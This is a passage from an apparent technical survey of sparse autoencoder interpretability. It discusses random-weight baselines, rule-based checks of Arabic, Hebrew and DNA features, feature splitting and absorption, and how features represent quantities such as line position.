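| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 | about 10% | – |

At least 14% of the larger SAE's features, or about 18,000, fired in the Pile sample but not in the RedPajama sample. Many features that never fired in short stretches of text did fire in longer ones. The smaller SAE had fewer rarely active features, so Paulo and colleagues suggested that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training text.

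For these features, the wrong collection leaves a gap in the evidence, which is easier to notice than a misleading pattern. A feature is more likely to mislead a reader when it fires weakly in a collection that lacks its main subject. In a collection that never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the top examples of the Golden Gate Bridge feature might all be about other monuments and tourist attractions, and a reader would name the feature after those. Comparing the feature's highest activation in each collection would reveal the mistake, because it would be much lower in the collection that never mentions the bridge.

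We cannot tell from the counts whether features that fire in both collections mean the same thing in each. A direct test would be to write an explanation of a feature from one collection and check it on the other. Even within one collection, a feature with coherent top examples may not fire reliably. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that rare features often stop firing when the same text is paraphrased.

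The argument about near neighbours also applies to SAEs. With a ReLU encoder, a feature's activations at two tokens can differ by at most ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖x − y‖, for any direction of wᵢ. If the language model puts similar tokens close together, a feature with a random direction and a high threshold may therefore fire on a coherent group of them. Experiments on SAEs are needed to test whether learned features fire on more coherent groups than random ones do.

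### Shuffled and random language models

A model's activity depends both on the text and on how the model processes it. An SAE could therefore find coherent features that reflect only regularities in the text. Researchers separate the two influences by training an SAE on an untrained language model and checking which coherent features it still finds.

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not find explanations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

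Single-token features survive because even a random network starts from the same vector every time it reads the same token. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show with a simple calculation how structure in the input can pass through random weights. Suppose an input vector is a combination of a few entries from a dictionary, x = Dz, where z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

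Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by the random matrix W changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves z unchanged, so an SAE may be able to recover z from the output. In experiments with small random networks, the outputs also seemed to be somewhat sparser than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or increasing it matters more in a random language model.

Their main experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of each model in five versions:

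- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained model's starting vectors for tokens
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the starting vector at every token.

For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether the feature fired on the highlighted tokens in a passage. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with noisy inputs scored close to chance.

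The last version has trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, and it scored far worse than the models with random weights. The scores therefore depended more on whether each token always had the same vector than on whether the network had been trained.

In the untrained model, one feature's top examples are on the word "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaching, running shoes and equipment for medical training, all with almost the same activation. In a model with random weights, another feature fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". Its explanation was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which misses the shared letters that a person reading the highlighted tokens would see at once. A good explanation of either feature would be easy to write and would predict its activations very well, but we would learn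 nothing from it about what a trained model represents.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the total activation in the top examples that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ · log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In the random models, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Some features in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activations well. These are the features one hopes to find, but an average score does not separate them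 from the single-token ones.

Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. A feature that fires on "big", "large" and "huge" has a higher entropy than one that fires on "bank" only in the financial sense, but the second may require more understanding of context. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bricken and colleagues read the features and noticed that most of those from the shuffled model were trivial or hard to explain. Heap and colleagues compared average scores, which do not penalise trivial features. Model size also matters, since the random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed in larger models.

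Trained models have many single-token features too. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that they make up a significant portion of the features in public SAEs, and suggests that they arise because single words and pairs of words recur in training text far more often than any particular wider context. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* finds that, among 3.5 million features in five models, single-token features are concentrated in the earliest layer. A coherent set of examples is therefore least informative when every highlighted token is the same word, especially in an early layer.

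### Random directions inside the SAE

Instead of randomising the language model, one can keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions dᵢ are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
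- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights wᵢ are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

For 200 features from each SAE, one language model wrote an explanation based on up to 15 top examples. Another used the explanation to predict whether the feature fired on each of 100 other passages. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 90% for an ordinary SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The restricted SAEs had features for "terms related to measurements and quantities" and for words expressing kindness. These resemble the features reported in papers about ordinary SAEs.

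The researchers also compared the SAEs on three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activity vectors that the SAE reproduces. Probing tests how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment. Editing tests whether changing feature values can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. These are the results for one SAE design in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

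| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues support their claim that the baselines match ordinary SAEs with scores from two different baselines, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs on each test. Neither baseline matches the ordinary SAE on both tests. Across all the models and layers they tested, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. They ran the test of explanations only once, so they could not check whether the difference between 88% and 90% is significant.

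The randomness of the baselines is also debatable. Only the encoder determines when a feature fires, so an SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still learns its receptive fields, even though its decoder directions are random or nearly random.

The soft-frozen directions are not very close to random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

d = 0.8 · r + 0.6 · u

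where u is any direction perpendicular to r. If u points towards some concept, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. For a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical similarity would be about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature being able to point exactly in the direction of a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the SAE succeeds without learning meaningful directions. The calculation is sound, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a feature to be useful. They did tighten the limit to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible similarity to about 0.3. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so even quite small movements away from the starting direction are enough for fairly good scores.

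The frozen encoder is the best test of receptive fields because each of its features responds to a random direction. Only about 30% of its features had explanations with an accuracy above 70%, while the ordinary SAE averaged 90%, so learned directions produce receptive fields that are easier to explain. But 30% of 73,728 features is still about 22,000, more than enough to supply a paper with convincing examples. The share of good features in a random sample is therefore much better evidence that an SAE has learned something than a selection of good features, which a frozen encoder can also provide.

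### Whether the fault lies in the scores or the features

Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones, but that average explanation scores don't reflect this. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* likewise lists their study among examples of benchmark failure.

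If trained and random systems get the same score, that score cannot show whether the trained system has learned anything. Evaluating the features themselves requires a test that random features fail, or a case in which the right answer is known.

Korznikov and colleagues found direct evidence that an SAE can rebuild its input well from the wrong features. They generated artificial activity vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

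The researchers argue that real data would be harder still, because real features are correlated. But their test has more interference between features than the real case. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active directions of equal strength produce interference of about 0.1 × √20, or 45% of one direction's strength. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation with 160 active features gives about 26%. The recovery rates should not be read as estimates for real SAEs.

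Random features also fail some tests. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. They suggest language is different because individual words are already sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not correspond to anything so simple in the input.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching (2026)* gives a more recent example with language models. The method matches corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics or terms in different languages, by comparing which SAE features are active on them, giving more weight to rare features. As a control, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same number of features, 131,072, and the same number active at a time. They decided in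 advance not to credit the SAE with the result if the random features did about as well on at least half of the tasks.

The SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The score was the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct match in the candidate list, so a perfect system scores 1. The SAE's lead was between 0.10 and 0.55 on formal mathematics, and between 0.07 and 0.30 on terms from knowledge graphs and different languages. The random features did worse than the model's original activity vectors on every task in the main comparison. Here, the set of features that fire on a text carries information that random directions do not. But the control resembles the frozen encoder, and an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder can learn, might do considerably better.

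## Features checked against a computable definition: Arabic, Hebrew and DNA

A person or a language model usually judges whether a passage fits a feature's explanation. For a few concepts, a program can decide instead. For example, a character's Unicode number shows whether it belongs to the Arabic script, so a program can label millions of tokens, including those that don't activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues used such rules to test features for Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences in their one-layer model.

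### How the score works

They gave each token a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

score(s) = log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

Here s is a string of one or more tokens ending at the token being scored. P(s) is the probability of that string in all the training text, and P(s | concept) is its probability in text of the chosen kind. A score above zero means the string is more likely in that kind of text than in the training text overall. An activation can depend on earlier tokens, so the researchers scored several strings ending at the same token and kept the highest result. They used a logarithm because a feature's activation adds to the model's scores for possible next tokens, which are also on a logarithmic scale.

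For a script, Bayes' rule makes the calculation simple:

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

If every character in s is Arabic, P(Arabic | s) is 1. Otherwise, the researchers set it to 10⁻¹⁰. For strings of whole characters, the score is therefore practically binary. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms an all-Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with any non-Arabic character scores about −16.4.

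The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two fragments, neither of which has a Unicode number. For these tokens, Bricken and colleagues sampled occurrences and used the share that came from Arabic text. A fragment that is Arabic 10% of the time scores ln(0.1/0.0013), or about 4.3, so a threshold of zero counts it as Arabic even in the 90% of cases where it isn't. The rule makes the opposite error with spaces and punctuation marks. They belong to other Unicode blocks, so a full stop at the end of an Arabic sentence counts as non-Arabic.

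### The Arabic script feature

The feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. The share of Arabic among the tokens on which it fires means more next to the 0.13% that chance would give:

| Activations | Arabic share | Enrichment over chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | about 620-fold |
| Weakest | 25% | about 190-fold |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 750-fold |

The highest possible enrichment is 1/0.0013, or about 770-fold. Even the weakest activations are far from random, although three quarters of them are not on Arabic.

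Enrichment is easy to overrate when a concept is rare. Suppose a feature fired on all text in non-Latin scripts, which made up 2% of tokens. Arabic would make up 6.5% of its activations, a 50-fold enrichment, but "Arabic script" would be a poor explanation of the feature.

Bricken and colleagues prioritized specificity over sensitivity because they mainly wanted to rule out polysemanticity. Above an activation of 5, an unrelated second meaning could account for at most 2% of the feature's activations. The test is much weaker at lower activations. The score can show that a token is not Arabic, but not what it is. Weak activations could therefore reflect a second meaning, interference or related concepts, and someone has to read the passages to find out which.

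By contrast, among the top-20 examples for all the same model's neurons combined, the researchers found only one in Arabic script. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activity best matched the Arabic feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

### From specificity to sensitivity

None of these percentages gives the share of Arabic text on which the feature fires. To get it, one also needs the feature's firing rate, the share of all tokens on which it fires. In N tokens, the number that are Arabic and also activate the feature can be counted in two ways:

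specificity × firing rate × N = sensitivity × concept rate × N

Dividing both sides by the concept rate and by N gives

sensitivity = specificity × firing rate / concept rate

Bricken and colleagues do not give the firing rate of the Arabic feature. If it were 0.1%, the sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.1 / 0.13, or about 62%, and the feature would miss more than a third of Arabic tokens. Other firing rates give very different answers with the same specificity:

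| Assumed firing rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 12% |
| 0.05% | 31% |
| 0.10% | 62% |
| 0.16% | almost 100% |

A specificity of 81% is therefore compatible with almost any sensitivity.

The feature's correlation with the rule narrows the range. Over 40 million tokens, Bricken and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the Arabic score cut at zero. Consider a feature that fires equally strongly on a share q of Arabic tokens and never on anything else. Because Arabic tokens are so rare, this feature's correlation with a yes-or-no rule for Arabic is almost exactly √q. Firing on other text or firing unevenly lowers the correlation, so √q is the maximum for any feature with sensitivity q. A correlation of 0.74 therefore requires a sensitivity of at least 0.74², or about 55%. By the formula, the firing rate is then between roughly 0.09% and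 0.16%, which makes the assumed 0.1% plausible.

The correlation does not measure sensitivity, though. If a feature fired on every Arabic token and no others, its receptive field would match the rule perfectly, but with an activation of 1 on half of those tokens and 9 on the other half, its correlation would be only 0.78.

### What the Arabic feature misses

The feature's misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those five places.

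The feature also does not fire on the beginnings of split characters. For instance, the letter ث becomes two tokens, one for each of its bytes, and the feature typically fires only on the second. A third feature fires on the first. A reader of the top examples would hardly notice this, since people don't see half-characters on a page.

Both gaps make "Arabic script" too broad as an explanation of this one feature, but they do not mean that the model fails to represent Arabic at those tokens. Finding all the Arabic text would require the other two features as well. This one is probably enough to tell whether a document contains any Arabic, because it fires on many tokens in any reasonably long passage.

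### DNA, where the rule was at fault

People write DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The rule treats the letters as random, each with a probability of ¼, and estimates P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. This can give high scores to short strings that aren't DNA. If the token "CAT" makes up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, its score is ln((1/64) / (1/100,000)), or about 7.4, even when it refers to the animal. Bricken and colleagues therefore scored only groups of two or more tokens.

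The DNA feature has a correlation of 0.8 with this rule after a cut at zero. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower activations the feature often fired where the rule did not. To find out which was wrong, the researchers looked at random examples from four activation levels, including zero, some where the rule fired and some where it didn't. The feature was right about the presence of DNA in all but two of the disagreements.

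Some of these sequences had spaces between groups of letters, as in "TGG AGT", and a space makes the rule fail. In another example, the feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". The punctuation is not DNA, but the 5' marks one end of a DNA strand, so a sequence should come next. This is an error if the explanation is "DNA", but not if it is "DNA, or a sign that DNA is about to follow". The second explanation seems more natural for a model whose task is to predict the next token.

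In another case, the rule fired on a DNA sequence one token before the feature did. The feature sometimes misses the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, when there is still little evidence that the text is DNA, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

These corrections bring judgement back into a test meant to avoid it. They can also bias the result, because re-examining only the disagreements can raise the feature's score but never lower it. If the feature and the rule both fired on text that merely looked like DNA, the error would still count as an agreement. A fair check samples both agreements and disagreements, as the researchers' grid of examples did.

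Only artificial data, like the vectors that Korznikov and colleagues built from known directions, completely removes the problem of faulty rules. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses such data to calculate how well each SAE feature detects the known direction it matches best. But tests on artificial data provide no information about features of real text.

### Hebrew, where several faults combine

The Hebrew feature's correlation with its rule is only 0.55, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 30%. Bricken and colleagues trace this partly to the feature and partly to the rule. The feature is highly specific at strong activations but fires weakly on some other scripts. The rule classes spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew, and the strong activations that count as errors seem to be largely on these.

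Splitting characters across tokens probably lowers the correlation too. Most Hebrew characters begin with the same byte, and a separate feature fires on that byte. If every Hebrew character were split into two tokens, half of all Hebrew tokens would be first halves. A feature that fired only on second halves would then have a sensitivity of at most 50% and a correlation of at most √0.5, or 0.71.

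To help show how much of the disagreement is noise, the researchers trained a second one-layer model on the same text from a different random starting point. They then trained an SAE on it and looked for the feature whose activations best matched those of each original feature.

| Feature | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
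| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Each feature resembles its counterpart more closely than it resembles the rule. If both Hebrew features had a correlation of 0.55 with the rule and departed from it independently, their correlation with each other would be about 0.55², or 0.30, far below the actual 0.92. So the two features must depart from the rule in mostly the same places. Punctuation and split characters, which would affect both models alike, would explain this much better than random errors in training.

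### Concepts that no simple rule can define

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. The results show that an SAE can learn features this specific, but not how many of its features are this specific. The researchers thought it would be hard to write a rule at all for most features, such as one about fantasy games. A list of words like "dragon" and "quest" would miss many discussions of games and include fairy tales, so we would learn little about the feature from low agreement with the list.

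Researchers can avoid hand-picking features by choosing a family of simple concepts in advance and testing all of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this with the first letters of words, which can be checked exactly. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity vector directly, and then found the SAE feature with the most similar direction. They used several hundred SAEs, including a large public set for Gemma 2 2B, and none in that set matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

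One feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, so both could be 81%, or specificity could be 100% and sensitivity 68%. The feature fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead.

A program can also search for the rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived them from the weights of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A typical rule predicts that a feature will fire on "then" if "If" came earlier. Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description, and the rules generally worked less well in later layers. The test compared each feature's 100 strongest examples with 100 on which it was silent, so it left out weak activations. A list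 of 100 word pairs may also predict a feature well without showing a person what the pairs have in common.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features in a notation that shows roughly where computable definitions end. A "symbol" matches an exact string, such as "color". A "lexeme" also matches "colors" and "coloring", which a program could handle with a dictionary. A "field" matches anything in a category, such as "red" or "blue" for colours, but a category like "political title" has no complete list. A language model decides what matches, so the descriptions are more precise in form than ordinary sentences but still depend on the model's judgement.

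Human labels can replace a rule for some concepts. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used 252,284 tokens of text in which every word already had a part-of-speech label, such as noun or verb. A classifier could recover the labels from the features of an SAE for Llama 3 8B, but each category was spread over a group of features, and the size of the group varied widely between parts of speech. This approach works for parts of speech because they are common. A text of that size would contain only about 330 Arabic tokens if Arabic were as rare as in Bricken and colleagues' training text, and a concept found in one token per million would probably not appear at all.

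Rules about characters are also limited because a feature may respond to meaning regardless of script. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the features active at the end of the same sentence in each. In Google's Gemma 3 models, an average of 58% of the features active in either version were active in both, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. The sample was only 30 sentences with their paraphrases. Still, a Unicode rule would give opposite answers for the two versions of a sentence, so it could not define what the shared features respond to.

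## How several features divide one concept between them

The Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fires instead. Neither feature's top examples would show this, because top examples never include text on which a feature does not fire. Explaining such a gap requires looking at related features too.

### One base64 feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in their 512-feature dictionary and three in their 4,096-feature dictionary. Together, the three seem to cover the same tokens as the single feature. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third had no obvious rule.

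The model probably has a separate feature for digits because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits. It splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", so the token after a single-digit token cannot be another digit. The characters in a random string are otherwise independent, so without this tokenization the model should gain nothing by treating digits separately. The letter and digit features promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit feature gives much less weight to digits.

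The third feature responds particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 writes every three bytes of data as four characters, and "ICAg" stands for three spaces, so this token is six spaces. That suggested the feature was for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. To check, the researchers had to decode the feature's top examples, but a passage cut from a longer string may begin in the middle of a group of four characters. They therefore picked the part of each passage that decoded to the most printable characters.

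Some stretches of random data decode to printable characters by luck, so picking the best part favours the hypothesis. The letter and digit features serve as a control. None of their top examples contained parts that decode to text, while all of the third feature's top examples did.

Someone who saw only the letter feature would probably call it "base64". Its correlation with a rule for base64 strings is 0.38, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 14%. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the rule, which also accepts hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F), even though those have a separate feature.

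### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several that have narrower receptive fields. A single base64 feature split into three, and then into many more in a dictionary of 16,384 features.

The new features often differ in what they predict as well as in where they fire. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose has a narrower version in the 16,384-feature dictionary that fires on "the" in text about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Features can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so they don't form a simple family tree.

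Features that split from a common source tend to have similar directions, so a researcher can look for related features among a feature's nearest neighbours. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of very specific features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, researchers would not need to find a single correct dictionary size.

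Splitting does little harm when each part has a clear rule. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split when an added feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, and each one after that raised it by less than 0.01.

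A general feature can also disappear altogether. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model itself uses the broader category, no single feature represents it after the split.

### Feature absorption

The division of a concept is harder to notice when the general feature remains but has exceptions. Chanin and colleagues traced what happens in one such case, where the feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short".

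A separate feature fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature typically does, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

To see whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers had it name the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time. They measured the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other 25. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference far more than removing any other feature. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore gave later layers information about the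 word's spelling as well as its identity.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The top examples of both features look perfect, with words starting with S in one list and forms of "short" in the other. Readers can't tell from these lists that the first feature has an exception or that the second carries information about spelling.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and t its direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activity vector is s for an ordinary S word and s + t for "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption:

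| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | s − δt | s |
| "short" | t | t + δs |

On "short", the general feature has an activation of (s − δt) · (s + t) = 1 − δ, and the word feature has an activation of 1. The rebuilt vector is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

which is exactly right for every δ. With no absorption (δ = 0), the two activations add up to 2. With full absorption (δ = 1), the general feature is silent and the total is 1. If "short" made up 5% of the text and other S words 20%, the average total would fall from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE loses no accuracy and pays a smaller penalty, so training favours absorption.

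This proof uses a penalty on activations alone. If the penalty also counts the length of each direction, absorption still lowers it, but by less. The absorbing feature's direction grows to length √2, so the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.4. TopK SAEs have no penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the k places for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the calculation by training an SAE with four features on artificial activity vectors made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed arrangement when one occurred only in the presence of another.

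The general feature may still fire weakly. When the researchers let the strength of the general direction vary, its feature sometimes had an activation of 0.22 where it should have been 1. Some weak activations may therefore occur on clear examples of a concept, and a higher threshold would remove them along with the noise.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words again:

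1. For each letter, find the feature or group of split features that best detects it.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but a linear probe still gets the letter right.
3. On each of those words, estimate how much removing each active feature would hurt the model's ability to name the letter.
4. Count a case of absorption if one feature's effect exceeds every other's by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe.

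The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active features per token, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the general feature still fires weakly.

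The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a feature at the original word has little effect. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a later collection of SAE tests called SAEBench avoids this problem by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's result:

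share of feature j = fⱼ(x) · (dⱼ · p) / (x · p)

Here p is the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption when the main features are inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the total. This test works in any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

First letters may also be an unusually bad case, because "short" always starts with S, while many relations between concepts are looser. In another of Chanin and colleagues' artificial tests, the narrower direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption was then only partial, and the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

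### Attempts to prevent it

Absorption requires a mismatch between a feature's encoder and its decoder. The general feature's encoder must subtract t when computing whether the feature fires, but its decoder must leave t out of the direction it adds back. The forum post *toy models of feature absorption in saes* reports that forcing the two sets of weights to be the same removes absorption in small artificial examples. In a real SAE, this might increase interference, because differences between encoder and decoder weights also help to limit it.

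Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead. They require the first few features to rebuild the activity vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the vector rebuilt from the first m features. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not. If the general feature were silent on "short", the smallest group would rebuild that word badly, and the loss would rise. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs did best on SAEBench when the number of active features was moderate. Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE itself, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does.

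*SynthSAEBench* compares SAE designs on artificial activity vectors. Each vector combines about 34 of 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a narrower feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent are never active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

The researchers trained five SAE designs with 4,096 features each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true directions best and had the features that best detected them, although they rebuilt the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one after another, rebuilt the vectors well by using interference between directions, without learning the true features.

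No SAE design was perfect, even though each concept in the data had its own direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs. The SAEs had only a quarter as many features as there were true directions, so they could not have found every direction. The researchers chose this ratio because they assume that real models also represent more things than an SAE has features for.

### Features that share out a quantity

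Some concepts vary along a scale. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies one example, the number of characters since the last line break. To predict the next break in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, a language model must track this number, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

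Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and ran it through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They calculated each feature's average activation for each number of characters so far in the line. The activation of ten features rose and fell smoothly with this count, each over a different range. The ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once, and the ranges are wider further along the line. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location.

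The passages that activate one of these features may have no word, subject or style in common. They share only the position of the activating token, which might be roughly 35 to 55 characters into its line. A reader looking for a common theme might therefore dismiss the feature as meaningless. Even a reader who counted characters would learn only a rough range from one feature, because the model's estimate of the position depends on which features are active and how strongly.

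In the model's activity, the average vectors for successive character counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Each of the ten features covers a stretch of this curve, and together they closely approximate all 150 points on it. The features did not come from splitting a broader "character count" feature. Changing the model's position on the curve changed whether it predicted a line break, so the model uses this count.

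T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar features in public SAEs. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and looked for features whose average activation varied strongly with position in the line. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks near character 69. In each model they examined, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line. The features' automatic explanations were often plausible but didn't mention position.

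### Concept manifolds

A smooth curve or surface like the one for character counts is called a manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues looked for others. They found them in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours, dates and other concepts. An SAE could represent a manifold in three ways, which would give its features very different receptive fields:

- **Capture.** The same small group of features fires on every value, and only their strengths change. For years, each feature would have all years in its receptive field.
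- **Shattering.** Different features fire on different values, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many features with overlapping and partly redundant fields are active, and no small group accounts for the whole concept.

On artificial data with known manifolds, capture worked best when the SAE had about as many active features as the data. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the five SAE designs tested achieved capture. Rebuilding a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions, which is called dilution. For example, a feature that fires on years ending in 7 can identify a year only when combined with the features for decades.

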